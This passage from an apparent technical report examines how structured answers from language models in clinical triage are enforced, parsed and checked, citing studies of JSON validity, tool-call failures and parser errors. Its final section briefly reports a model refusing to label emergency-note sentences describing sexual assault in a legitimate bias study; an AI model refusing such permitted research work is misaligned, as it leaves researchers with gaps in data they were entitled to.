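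| Full answer | Model's own probability | Invalid answers removed | Tokens blocked one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent hospital review | 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent Primary Care | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12 | 0.12 ÷ 0.52 = 0.23 | 0.60 |
| A&E | 0.40 | 0.40 ÷ 0.52 = 0.77 | 0.40 |

Removing the invalid answers leaves A&E as clearly the most probable answer, but constrained decoding favours Urgent Primary Care. At the first step it permits "Urgent", because a valid level starts with that word. At the second step, "Primary Care" is the only permitted continuation, so its probability rises from 0.20 to 1. The output can therefore refer the patient to a GP even though most of the model's probability was on answers that meant going to hospital.

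In general, constrained decoding divides the probability of each valid answer by the permitted share at every step along the way:

**probability with blocking = p(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)**

Each Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens at that step. Dividing each answer's original probability by the product of its Z values gives 0.12 ÷ (1 × 0.20) = 0.60 for Urgent Primary Care and 0.40 ÷ 1 = 0.40 for A&E. An answer's probability rises most when the model assigned most of the probability to forbidden tokens at a step leading to that answer.

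A developer can sample from the model's own distribution restricted to valid answers by letting the model write the severity freely and starting again whenever the result is invalid. In this example, that would take about 1.9 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.52). This method is slower than blocking invalid tokens and has no fixed limit on attempts, which helps explain why providers block tokens instead.

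Developers can make such reversals less likely by choosing labels that don't start the same way as other plausible answers. "GP today" would be safer than "Urgent Primary Care", since few phrases that start with "GP" mean "go to hospital". Putting the rationale first may also help, because the model will already have written where the patient should go when it reaches the severity field. Developers who run the model locally can test both ideas by comparing constrained and free answers to the same messages.

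### Failures that the application has to catch

| Failure | How software can detect it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| No call, only text | The response contains no tool call | Ask again and name the tool, then pass the text to a nurse |
| Wrong or invented tool | The name isn't the submit tool's | Ask again with only the submit tool available |
| Several calls | More than one call in the response | Accept if they agree, otherwise ask a person |
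| Arguments cut off | The response is marked as incomplete | Ask again with a higher limit on length |
| Refusal | The response is marked as a refusal | Pass the message to a person |
| Missing field, extra field or unlisted value | Comparison with the schema | Return the error and ask again |
| Valid fields with a wrong value | Nothing in the format | Check the content |

Providers expect that a model will sometimes return no tool call. The sample code in Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* has a branch that prints "No function call found in the response." In Google Cloud's *Vertex AI v1 API*, as in OpenAI's API, the default mode lets the model answer in text instead of making a call, and a separate mode permits only calls.

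Strict mode prevents a model from calling a tool that doesn't exist, but the model can still choose the wrong one. If it also has a search tool, it may call that instead and never submit an answer. OpenAI recommends writing code that assumes a reply may contain several calls, and offers a setting that limits each reply to one. If a model submits both "Self-care" and "A&E" for the same patient, software that keeps only the last call will record whichever came second. On OpenAI models that a customer has trained further, strict mode is switched off for the calls in any reply that contains more than one.

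Ignoring extra fields would have let the calls that Ronacher inspected pass validation. But in a clinical tool, an invented field could hold something important, such as `"severity_if_feverish": "A&E"`, so it is safer to keep the original output for review, even if the application accepts the three expected fields.

A message that doesn't belong in triage causes a different kind of failure. If a patient asks to move an appointment, none of the three severity levels applies, but the schema requires one, so the model is likely to return "Self-care". OpenAI warns that a model "will always try to adhere to the provided schema", which can lead it to make things up when the input is unrelated to the task. It suggests telling the model to return an empty value in such cases. With the schema above, the developer would first have to add an empty value to the permitted severity levels.

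### Retrying, and checking the content

In a retry, the application sends the error back to the model, for example "severity must be Self-care, Urgent Primary Care or A&E", and asks for a new call. How well this works depends on why the calls fail. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 calls are invalid. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, three attempts leave about 8 messages without a valid answer (1,000 × 0.2³). If instead 100 messages fail every time because of something in their content, and the other 900 fail one time in nine, the first attempt still produces about 200 failures, but three attempts leave about 101. Developers should therefore limit the number of retries and examine the messages that keep failing.

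Retrying until an answer is valid doesn't make it more likely to be right. The error message changes the prompt, so the second answer may differ from the first in its medical content as well as its form. If a model's first answer, "hospital today", is rejected and its second, "Urgent Primary Care", is accepted, the valid answer is the less cautious one. Logging every attempt makes such changes visible.

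*EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses a retry loop to check the model's medical work rather than the format of its output. The model investigates a case by calling tools that open sections of the patient's record or search the medical literature. To give its diagnosis, it calls a "finish" tool. A supervising program then either accepts the call or sends the model back for more evidence.

The program makes two checks. One measures how undecided the model is among the possible diagnoses, using the probabilities that the model itself reports:

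**H = −Σ p log₂ p**

If the model reports probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three diagnoses, H is about 1.49. At 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it falls to about 0.56. The other check measures the share of available record sections that the model has opened. A model that reports 90% probability for one diagnosis after opening two of eight sections could pass the first check and fail the second.

Both checks have limits that Zeng and colleagues partly acknowledge. A model that is confidently wrong reports a low H, and opening a section of the record doesn't prove that the model used it. The program also relaxes its requirements as the investigation goes on, and when the system reaches the maximum number of steps, it returns a diagnosis even if the program never approved one. A clinic using such a system would need to mark unapproved diagnoses, which would otherwise look the same as approved ones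 in the record.

Another kind of check examines the content of the model's output. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a clinical text into short statements and retrieves related facts from the patient's record for each one. A second language model, called an LLM judge, then labels each statement Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed. In one model-written hospital summary, the system flagged a statement that the patient was put on a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The notes gave a procedure as the reason. A schema could not have caught this error, because the sentence was valid text in a text field.

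The same method could check the rationale field of a submit tool against the patient's message. If the rationale for the shin message mentioned a fever, a judge should reject it, because the patient wrote that he otherwise felt fine. The application could then withhold the answer and alert a nurse.

It is less clear how much to trust such a judge. VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' final verdicts up to 92.7% of the time, while the clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time. This comparison favours the system, though Chung and colleagues take it as a sign that the system outperforms the average clinician. The final verdicts came from a majority vote and a review of disagreements, and an individual clinician would probably also agree more often with that consensus than with a single colleague. The clinicians also disagreed most about the statements that matter for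 a safety check. In model-written summaries, they agreed only 34.0% of the time on statements that at least one of them had marked Not Supported. Selecting statements with at least one such vote lowers the figure, but it still suggests that clinicians often differ over which statements the record does not support.

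## How a plain-text answer is turned back into data

When a model answers in text, the parser's rules determine which answers reach the record and in what form. Chan and colleagues used parsers for three of their seven models. The parser below is invented, but it uses the same "(condition, severity)" pattern and the shin message.

Suppose the prompt permits five conditions for this patient: "cellulitis", "bites, insect", "deep vein thrombosis", "contact dermatitis" and "Lyme disease". It also permits "inconclusive" and the usual three severity levels. The model writes:

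`My answer is (Cellulitis, urgent primary care).`

### Building the parser

A strict parser could process this in six steps:

1. **Find the answer.** The parser takes the last bracketed text that contains a comma, here `Cellulitis, urgent primary care`.
2. **Split the fields.** It cuts at the last comma, because a condition name may contain a comma and the severity levels don't.
3. **Normalise.** It removes spare spaces and ignores capitals, both in the answer and in the permitted lists.
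4. **Match the condition.** It accepts a permitted name, or an entry in a table of synonyms that a clinician has approved, such as "DVT" for deep vein thrombosis.
5. **Match the severity.** It applies the same rule to the three levels.
6. **Reject the rest.** If either match fails, it keeps the original text and alerts a person.

Correcting spelling in step 3 is risky. A program that picks the closest permitted name would correctly change "celulitis" to "cellulitis". But "hypethyroidism" is one letter away from both "hyperthyroidism" (an overactive thyroid) and "hypothyroidism" (an underactive thyroid), which need opposite treatments. The parser should reject ambiguous misspellings like this.

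A lenient parser is quicker to write. It ignores the brackets, searches the whole output, and stores the first permitted condition and the first permitted severity level that it finds. Here is what each parser does with six invented outputs:

| Output | Lenient parser | Strict parser |
|---|---|---|
| `(bites, insect, Urgent Primary Care)` | Stores it correctly | Stores it correctly |
| `(cellulitis, Urgent Primary Care) because the redness (small yesterday, larger today) is spreading` | Stores it correctly | Rejects it: reads "small yesterday, larger today" |
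| `(DVT, Urgent Primary Care)` | Finds no condition | Stores deep vein thrombosis, Urgent Primary Care |
| `(cellulitis or deep vein thrombosis, Urgent Primary Care)` | Stores cellulitis only | Rejects it |
| `(cellulitis, more than Self-care but not A&E)` | Stores Self-care | Rejects it |
| `(bites, insect, Self-care). But it is spreading, so (cellulitis, GP today)` | Stores the insect bite and Self-care | Rejects it: "GP today" is not a level |

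The lenient parser fills both fields for five of the six outputs and the strict parser for two, so the lenient parser scores higher on validity. But three of its five records misstate the model's answer, and in two of those three, the recorded advice for a patient with a spreading infection is to stay at home.

If the last bracketed text doesn't match the lists, the strict parser could go back to an earlier one. This would correct its mistake in the second row, but in the last row it would recover the insect bite and Self-care, which the model had just withdrawn. It is safer to have the model write "Final answer:" before its pair and have the parser read only what follows that phrase. If the phrase appears twice with different answers, the parser should reject both.

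### Loud and silent failures

A parsing failure is loud when the parser extracts no usable value, and silent when it stores a permitted value that isn't the model's answer. The strict parser's four failures above are all loud, and each takes some of a nurse's time or requires running the model again.

Silent failures are worse in a clinical record because nothing prompts anyone to check the stored value. The wrong value passes every format check, counts towards the validity score, and looks the same as a correct one. The queue software then sorts by it, and the next clinician may take it for the model's actual recommendation. If the service has discarded the original text, nobody can find the error later, even in an audit.

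Developers can also hide failures that would otherwise be visible by setting a default answer. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, tries a series of search patterns in order and keeps the last match for each. The first pattern fits more than 95% of outputs for most models. If the model gives no answer, the program picks one at random. This is reasonable for scoring an exam, where a random guess adds little on average. In a triage service, the same rule would record a random severity level when the model gave no answer for a patient.

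A loose fallback pattern doesn't always cause errors, but confirming this requires checking the extracted answers. For mathematics questions, *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) describes a list of patterns that starts with an explicit "Final answer is" and ends with any number found in the text. Because the last pattern could pick up a number that wasn't the answer, the researchers inspected the items by hand, and they found no such errors.

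### Words that drift off the list

Even when the parser finds the right text, its wording may not match a permitted value. Hein (2026), in *No More Mr. Nice Prompt*, describes this problem in a system that extracted data from kidney cancer pathology reports. The prompt asked for JSON and gave "Diffuse" as a permitted result for tissue stains, but the model returned "Diffusely", "diffuse positive" or "positive, diffusely". According to Hein, this vocabulary drift was among the most persistent failures documented in the team's 2025 *npj Digital Medicine* paper on the system, *Iterative refinement and goal articulation to optimize large language models for clinical information extraction*. The model also often added an introductory sentence before the JSON, although the prompt forbade it.

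A pathologist would understand "Diffusely", but an exact-match check rejects it with a visible error. "Diffuse positive" is harder to handle because it contains two facts, that the stain was positive and that it was widespread. Hein's later schema has separate fields for the result and the pattern, so it can record both. It also uses enums and a retry loop, which can handle synonyms. For example, if one note records the start of pembrolizumab and a later one records the end of Keytruda, a brand name for the same drug, the error message lists the patient's active treatments so that the model can reconcile the names.

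Older models had more basic trouble with formats. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (2024), used the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal pain to simulate diagnosis in an emergency department. The models, all based on Llama 2 from 2023, requested examinations and tests and then wrote a final diagnosis in a set format. They made a format error in the diagnosis once every three to five patients. The researchers could easily catch many of these errors, but concluded that a clinic would need extensive manual checks to ensure it read the output correctly. Current models follow such instructions far better, so these error rates no longer apply.

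The team's rules for reading the answers are still relevant because any parser needs similar ones. Hager and colleagues accepted medically correct alternative names for a disease, and if a model gave several diagnoses, they counted only the first. They added to a dictionary of synonyms for laboratory tests until it covered every request in their trial runs. However, when one model, Meditron, answered "gallstones" for most patients with cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, they counted this as a failure because the answer left out the inflammation. Accepting "gallstones" as a synonym would have greatly improved Meditron's score, but the records would have lost a distinction that matters for treatment.

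Matching terms to a list can be much harder than finding them. *Accurate Clinical Entity Recognition and Code Mapping of Anatomopathological Reports* (2025) reports separate F1 scores for the two steps on 560 pathology reports from a military hospital in Tunis. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system extracts, and a perfect score is 1. The system scored 0.96 for finding terms. For assigning codes, it scored 0.93 with LOINC, a dictionary of laboratory tests, 0.72 with the disease classification ICD-11, and 0.62 with SNOMED CT, a very large dictionary of clinical terms. The coding scores give rare and common codes equal weight, which may explain part of the gap. The system also used small specialised models, so a current chat model might do better. Even so, choosing among 989 NHS conditions is harder for a parser than choosing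 among three severity levels.

### Patterns, second models and judges

Pattern matching, as in the parser above, takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it can't handle wording that its developer didn't foresee. A second language model could interpret such wording, for example by reading "more than Self-care but not A&E" and returning "Urgent Primary Care". *Ovarian Stainology*, a database of stain results for ovarian tumours, was built partly this way. One step extracts tumour names and abbreviations from publications, and a later step uses a language model to assign each to a class in the World Health Organization's list.

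A second model can also change the answer while reformatting it. The extraction prompt in *REST* (2025), a test that gives reasoning models several problems at once, includes the instruction "Don't try to answer the original question." In a clinic, developers can reduce this risk by giving the second model only the first model's answer and the permitted list, not the patient's message.

Developers sometimes want a second model to correct the first model's answer. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model received the source document and the values the first model had extracted, which were details of documents rather than diagnoses. The second model's values matched the reference 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first model's. A second model used this way does more than parse, and in a comparison of answer formats it would give the text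 answers a second attempt that the tool calls didn't get.

An LLM judge can decide which category a plain-text answer belongs to or whether the answer is right. Marking it right or wrong usually requires a reference answer, which exists in a test but not for a new patient, so a live service can only use the judge to assign a category. If the text says "see someone fairly soon" and the judge picks a severity level, the judge is making the triage decision itself.

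### How often the readers get it wrong

The most detailed recent measurements come from general tests of text answers that involved no patients or tool calls. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tests covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics, and questions about a passage. They told each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, then scored the outputs by pattern matching. For comparison, a large language model judged each output against the reference answer. Human reviewers agreed with that model on 97.5% of 3,212 judgements.

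Pattern matching made many models look much worse than they were. The table shows three of the larger losses, in percentage points of accuracy:

| Model and task | Total loss | No answer extracted | Answer extracted but scored wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B, questions about a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |

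Qwen's loss on multiple choice was almost entirely silent, and it lowered the model by about 18 places in the ranking of 36. Gemma-3 27B lost nothing on the same task. A loss as large as Qwen's is several times the 7-point gap between t0 and s1.1 in the NHS test, so parsing alone could account for that gap.

Some of these silent errors would be detected in a clinic. In one example, the reference answer was 45 and the model wrote 45 inside typesetting code that draws a box around it. The program extracted the code along with the number, found no match, and marked the answer wrong. A clinical parser with a list of permitted answers would have rejected the same text and reported an error. The benchmark had no such check, so its figures probably overstate how often a strict clinical parser would fail silently.

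Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also tested an obvious compromise, which is to use pattern matching first and a model only when it finds nothing. Their model was a small classifier trained to compare an answer with the reference. These are the shares of outputs that each method scored correctly:

| Task | Patterns only | Model only when patterns find nothing | Model reads everything |
|---|---|---|---|
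| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Calling a model only when the pattern finds nothing recovers little, because it leaves the pattern's wrong matches uncorrected. On multiple choice, it closes 1.7 points of an 8.9-point gap. The other 7.2 points come from outputs where the pattern found something, so the program never called the model.

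Accuracy also depends heavily on which model acts as the judge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, an untrained judge with 0.6 billion parameters judged 50.2% of answers correctly, no better than chance, while one with 14 billion judged 98.6% correctly. Letting the judges reason first did not improve their accuracy. The reference judgements also came from a language model, which may inflate the scores of other language models, although the close agreement with human reviewers suggests that the effect is small.

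Other studies found smaller gains or none. When *REST* tried a second model in place of its extraction rules, one reasoning model's scores on five mathematics tests rose by 0.9 to 5.0 points and another's rose by 0.3 to 3.2. *REST* kept the rules because the second model cost more and could make the results less stable.

In *Noise or Nuance* (2025), a study of using language models to build databases of facts, pattern matching alone did best, with an F1 of 0.283, compared with 0.133 for extraction by a language model and 0.152 for patterns with a model as a fallback. Adding the fallback raised the share of correct items found only from 30% to 31%, but lowered the share of extracted items that were correct from 27% to 10%. The model was called when the patterns had found nothing, and it probably often supplied an answer where there was none.

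A second model that reads clinical answers needs to be allowed to return nothing. For example, on a test of short factual questions, the judge in *Probing Memes in LLMs* can label an answer "Not Attempted" as well as correct or incorrect. A triage service could use pattern matching to accept exact matches, send all other answers to a second model that may return "unclear", and pass the unclear ones to a nurse.

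That arrangement still requires checking the answers that the parser accepted, because misreadings among them go unflagged. Reviewers can compare a random sample of stored values with the original text. If they find no misreadings in 300 answers, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1% (3 ÷ 300). At 1,000 messages a day, that could still mean up to 10 misread answers daily. Lowering the limit to one a day would require checking about 3,000 answers and finding no misreadings.

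## How often each format yields an unusable answer

No clinical study appears to have compared how often the same model gives unusable answers through a submit tool and in a text pattern such as "(condition, severity)". The nearest evidence compares JSON requested only in the prompt with JSON enforced by a schema. In clinical tests, enforcement removed most or all invalid output. Without enforcement, failure rates ranged from zero to over 99%, depending on the model, task and parser.

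### The same notes with and without an enforced schema

The most careful comparison, *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used 70 admission notes from a teaching hospital in southern Taiwan. Three small open models had to improve the wording of each note without changing any clinical facts, and return JSON with four fields: the revised note and separate lists of changes, missing or unclear information, and safety concerns. The prompt included the schema in both conditions, and in one of them the software running the model also enforced it. Each model processed every note three times in each condition, which gave 1,260 outputs.

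An output failed if a program couldn't parse it after some automatic cleaning, or if it didn't have exactly the four fields with the right types. The program retried each failure once. The table shows how many of the 70 notes had valid output in each run:

| Model | Prompt only, first attempt | Prompt only, after a retry | Enforced, first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52–55 | 55–57 | 70 |
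| Llama3-Med42-8B | 67–68 | 68–70 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68–69 | 70 | 70 |

With the prompt alone, Mistral's first output was valid for 74–79% of notes, and the two Llama models' for 96–99%. With enforcement, no output failed, but 70 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of about 4% on similar notes (3 ÷ 70). The notes were also short, and no output seems to have reached the length limit, so the test did not cover JSON cut off at that limit, which enforcement can't prevent.

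Llama-3-8B's high score depended on the cleaning step. In all 210 of its prompted outputs, the model wrote text before the JSON despite instructions not to, and the parser skipped that text. A parser that accepted only bare JSON would have rejected all 210 outputs, giving Llama-3-8B the worst score instead of the best.

With Mistral, retrying fixed the failure for only 2 to 4 notes per run. Ten notes failed in all three runs even after the retry. They account for 30 of Mistral's 42 final failures, so most of the failures came from something about the notes rather than from chance.

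The position of the instructions also mattered. Mistral's software did not accept a separate system message, which normally holds the developer's instructions, so the team put the instructions and the note in a single user message. To test the effect, they ran Llama-3-8B 700 times with each layout. First attempts failed 12 times (1.7%) with separate messages and 55 times (7.9%) with a single message. The layout may therefore explain some of Mistral's failures, but probably not all, since 21–26% of its first attempts failed. Researchers who compare a tool with a text pattern should control for the position of the instructions, because a provider inserts tool definitions at a fixed place in the prompt, while a developer can put a text pattern anywhere.

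Enforcement also changed what Llama-3-8B wrote. Its typical revised note was as long as the original without enforcement, but only 85% as long with it. The typical note also kept fewer of the original's numbers under enforcement, only a third of them. No clinician checked whether the losses mattered, and the automatic count would record a number as lost if "5 mg" became "5mg". Even so, a hospital that turned on enforcement to fix parsing errors would need to check the edited notes again.

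Doctors in Bochum, Germany, met the same parsing problem when they tried to turn 30 outpatient reports on multiple sclerosis into a spreadsheet. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, started with a text prompt in the chat window of GPT-4o-mini. They counted three kinds of error in the columns of the 30 outputs:

| Method | Changed order | Omitted columns | Wrong names |
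|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 30 | 18 | 113 |
| Text prompt that stressed the structure | 21 | 21 | 147 |
| Structured-output function | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling the model more firmly to keep to the structure made two of the three kinds of error more common. All three disappeared when the team used the structured-output function, but the team also switched from the chat window to the programming interface and from a spreadsheet to JSON, so the schema may not explain the whole improvement.

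Even when the columns were correct, some values were unusable because dates or numbers were in the wrong form. When every field accepted any string, GPT-4o made 8 such errors and Gemini 1.5 Flash made 81. Specifying a type for each field reduced these to 3 and 52, and adding enums reduced them to 1 and 42. Two newer models, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Pro, made none with the final prompt.

Studies outside medicine show a similar benefit for small models. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five of them. Their outputs matched the schema 78.6% to 92.9% of the time with prompting alone and 100% of the time with constrained decoding.

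### When enforcement doesn't reach 100%

Constrained decoding does not always prevent invalid output. *LEAF* (2026) describes a system that reads respiratory cases in Traditional Chinese Medicine and marks each of 35 symptoms as present, absent or not mentioned. Although the system used vLLM's constrained decoding, one 7-billion-parameter medical model produced correct JSON for only 90% of a 21-case sample. Another model, Phi-4, sometimes wrapped its JSON in code-block markers, which a constraint on the whole reply should have prevented. This suggests that the constraint covered only part of the output. On the full data, 96.0% to 100% of outputs were valid, depending on the model.

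Large schemas lead to more unusable answers. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested models on long business documents and found that enforced modes could lower validity, partly because each provider supports only some features of the schema language. With a 369-field schema for company filings, no model produced valid output, with or without enforcement.

Results can also differ between providers. On 115 extraction tasks based on audio, Singh and colleagues found that enforcement raised the share of outputs that passed their JSON check from 77.3% to 86.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but lowered it from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The drop for GPT-5.4 is only about seven outputs. A submit tool with two or three fields is much simpler than these schemas and should fail less often, but developers should still measure its failure rate.

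### The "tool" test at Mount Sinai

Klang, Sorin and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models are poor clinical administrators*, report some of the highest failure rates in a clinical setting. They gave nine models small tables of emergency department visits to the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. The models had to count the visits that met one condition, or several at once, and return the number in JSON. The researchers asked for the number directly in some prompts and for step-by-step reasoning first in others.

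In a third arm, which the team called the "tool" approach, the models wrote Python code to find the number, and a separate program ran it. The model had to put the code inside JSON. This is quite different from a submit tool. The table shows how often the JSON was invalid:

| Model | Number only | Reasoning, then number | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0–99.6% | 32.3–47.4% | 84.0% |
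| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 0.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 0.1–0.5% | Not tested | 34–50% |

Llama-3.3-70B almost never failed when it returned a number, but 49 of its 50 attempts to return code failed. These failures look more like one repeated formatting habit than 49 separate mistakes, and a different parser might have recovered many of the outputs. Code is hard to put in JSON because it contains many quotation marks and line breaks, which need special notation inside a JSON string. A submit tool's rationale field could cause the same problem if the model quotes the patient and nothing enforces the schema.

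Klang and colleagues conclude that the code approach is more accurate, but that holds only for models that can return usable code. They dropped Llama-3.1-8B from the accuracy analysis because of its failures, and their chart of accuracy for the code arm also omits Llama-3.3-70B. In that arm, 98% of Llama-3.3-70B's outputs were invalid, so it could have been right at most 2% of the time. When it reasoned in text and then gave a number, it was right on 85.8% of the harder task. A hospital using that model would have received almost no usable answers if it had adopted the approach the study recommends.

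Few clinical studies report failure rates for actual tool calls. In the cancer-registry study by Fuchs and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b failed about one tool call in four. The kind of invalid value varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 12B mostly returned variations on a permitted code or its definition, which an enum would prevent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the GPT-OSS models most often returned no value, often with an explanation that the record held too little information. An enum would help in those cases only if it included a value for "unknown".

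Poser and colleagues also used tool calls, because the two older Claude models in their study had no other way to produce structured output. When every field accepted any string, Claude 3 Opus made 12 errors in the format of its values and Claude 3 Haiku made 100. The models that used a structured-output function made between 8 and 81. The two ranges overlap widely, and the choice of model clearly mattered, but no model used both methods, so the effect of the tool call itself is unknown.

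### The length and freedom of the answer

A model has more chances to break a format when it writes more. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) tested this with seven open models and about 105 hospital notes. One prompt asked for any medically relevant information, and others asked only for medications, symptoms or demographics. The models answered in JSON, XML or YAML, which are all notations for named fields. The team did not use constrained decoding.

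Each range below runs from the worst model to the best, and shows the share of outputs that a standard parser could read:

| Request | JSON | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any relevant information | 59.8–100% | 39.3–61.7% | 23.4–52.3% |
| One named category | 94.4–100% | 81.6–98.4% | 75.1–97.8% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, narrowing the request raised the share of readable JSON from 59.8% to 97.8%. The team checked only whether the JSON was readable, not its fields or medical content. The rates still suggest that a two-field triage answer should fail much less often than an open-ended summary of a patient's record.

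The failure rate also varied by type of note. Under the open prompt, it was highest for physicians' notes, probably because they pack numbers, units and symbols together. A blood pressure such as 128/68 makes the JSON invalid if the model leaves out the quotation marks around it. Longer notes failed more often overall, though the link was weak. Discharge summaries were the longest notes, but they follow regular templates, and after adjusting for length they were easier to convert than nursing notes.

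Under the narrower prompts, 45.5% of the failures were outputs in which the program found no structured object, mostly because the model kept repeating the same text. Constrained decoding would supply missing quotation marks, but it might not stop a model from repeating itself inside a text field until it reached the length limit.

### Text patterns across 95 models

The largest set of clinical validity rates comes from *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), whose test is closer to the bracketed pair. The study ran 95 models on 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. Each task had its own text template, such as "Entity: ..., Type: ...", and its own script for extracting the answer. An output that did not follow the template was invalid. The study compares ways of prompting for text and does not include tool calls or enforced schemas.

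With instructions alone, 88 of the 95 models gave valid output more than 80% of the time. The leading general models did far better, but some smaller medical ones did not:

| Model | Instructions only | Step-by-step reasoning | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4% | 92.2% | 98.5% |
| BioMistral-7B | 90.6% | 24.4% | 92.7% |
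| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B | 56.1% | 50.3% | 95.7% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered validity for 62 models. Strong models usually lost little, with drops of half a percentage point or less for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but BioMistral-7B lost 66 points. One likely reason is that a long explanation gives a model more opportunities to depart from the template. Showing the model five worked examples raised validity for 81 models, including a gain of almost 40 points for Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B. Adding examples is therefore an easy way to get more valid answers from services that have to use text.

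Reasoning doesn't always make output less valid. With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave more valid output in *BRIDGE* and failed much less often at Mount Sinai. The same model failed on 16% of outputs in *BRIDGE* with instructions alone, but on at least 96% at Mount Sinai when it had to return a bare number in JSON. Failure rates depend on the combination of model, prompt, task and parser, so a hospital can't safely assume that a rate from one project will hold in another.

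### Rates for newer models

Most of the models above date from 2023 to 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of the best current models. A separate team, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), report more recent clinical figures in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*. They had three inexpensive commercial models predict whether students would screen positive on a depression questionnaire, based on the students' results on other questionnaires. The interface forced the models to return JSON, and the prompt specified three fields: a label, a probability and the evidence. An output counted as valid if the program could recover a usable probability from it, with some repair if necessary.

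There were 2,186 students in the main test, and each model answered under four prompts:

| Model | Invalid outputs per prompt | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0–1 | 0–0.05% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 4–140 | 0.2–6.4% |

Gemini did worst with a prompt that gave detailed rules but no examples, and best with the same rules plus four examples. Some cheap models now very rarely produce invalid output when the answer is short, but for others the rate can still depend heavily on the prompt. The study did not compare JSON with a text pattern or a tool call.

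No clinical study appears to have published validity rates for the most capable models of late 2026. These models probably fail very rarely on a two-field answer, so a fair comparison of formats would need a large sample. If one format failed on 1 in 1,000 answers and the other on 1 in 2,000, a test with 1,000 patients would produce on average 1 failure in the first format and 0.5 in the second.

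### Dropped, wrong, guessed or retried

Researchers can drop an unusable answer from the score, count it as wrong, fill in a default or ask the model again. Clinical studies have used all four methods, and the choice can change which format looks better.

Dropping unusable answers makes little difference when there are few of them. Poser and colleagues combined three models by majority vote and left out the 3 of 540 values on which no two models agreed. Counting those as errors would raise the error rate only from 6.7% to 7.2%. But when failures are common, results based on the remaining answers can be very misleading. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a non-medical study, dropped the 1.51% of its outputs that were invalid. It reported validity rates alongside its scores and warned against judging a model by its score alone if the model seldom gives a readable answer.

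Counting invalid answers as wrong avoids this problem for accuracy, but it doesn't work for every measure. In the depression study, the team counted invalid outputs as errors when they scored the yes-or-no predictions, but had to leave them out when they scored the probabilities because there was no number to score. For Gemini's worst prompt, the yes-or-no scores therefore cover 2,186 students, while the probability scores cover 2,046.

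Replacing invalid answers with default ones can inflate a model's score. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, *BRIDGE* replaced each invalid answer with a random label. If a model gave invalid answers to three quarters of the questions in a yes-or-no task, the random labels would still be correct for about 38% of all the questions. This narrows the score gap between reliable and unreliable models.

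A fixed default value can be worse, because it may have a clinical meaning. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* (2026) asked models how likely a patient's epileptic seizures were to start in each region of the brain. If a value was missing, ambiguous or not a number, the program recorded 0%. This is a simple penalty in a research score, but a surgeon would take 0% to mean that the model had ruled the region out.

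Allowing retries is closest to what a real service would do. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's output against clinical formatting rules and sends the specific errors back for correction, up to three times. The system records any output that is still invalid as a failure, and the paper proposes human review of such cases in a live service. A comparison of formats should give both the same number of attempts and report first-attempt results separately. Otherwise, a format that needs three attempts could look as reliable as one that needs one, even though patients would wait longer for answers.

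### Missing answers in emergencies

These choices matter most when failures are concentrated among certain patients. In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (2026), a Mistral model labelled the tone of sentences in psychiatric emergency notes and initially left less than 1% of them unlabelled. These included some that the model refused to process because they described sexual assault. The researchers recovered some labels with a simple rule and reran the model on other sentences, including the refusals. Dropping the unlabelled sentences would have removed little data overall, but some of it would have come from records of assault.

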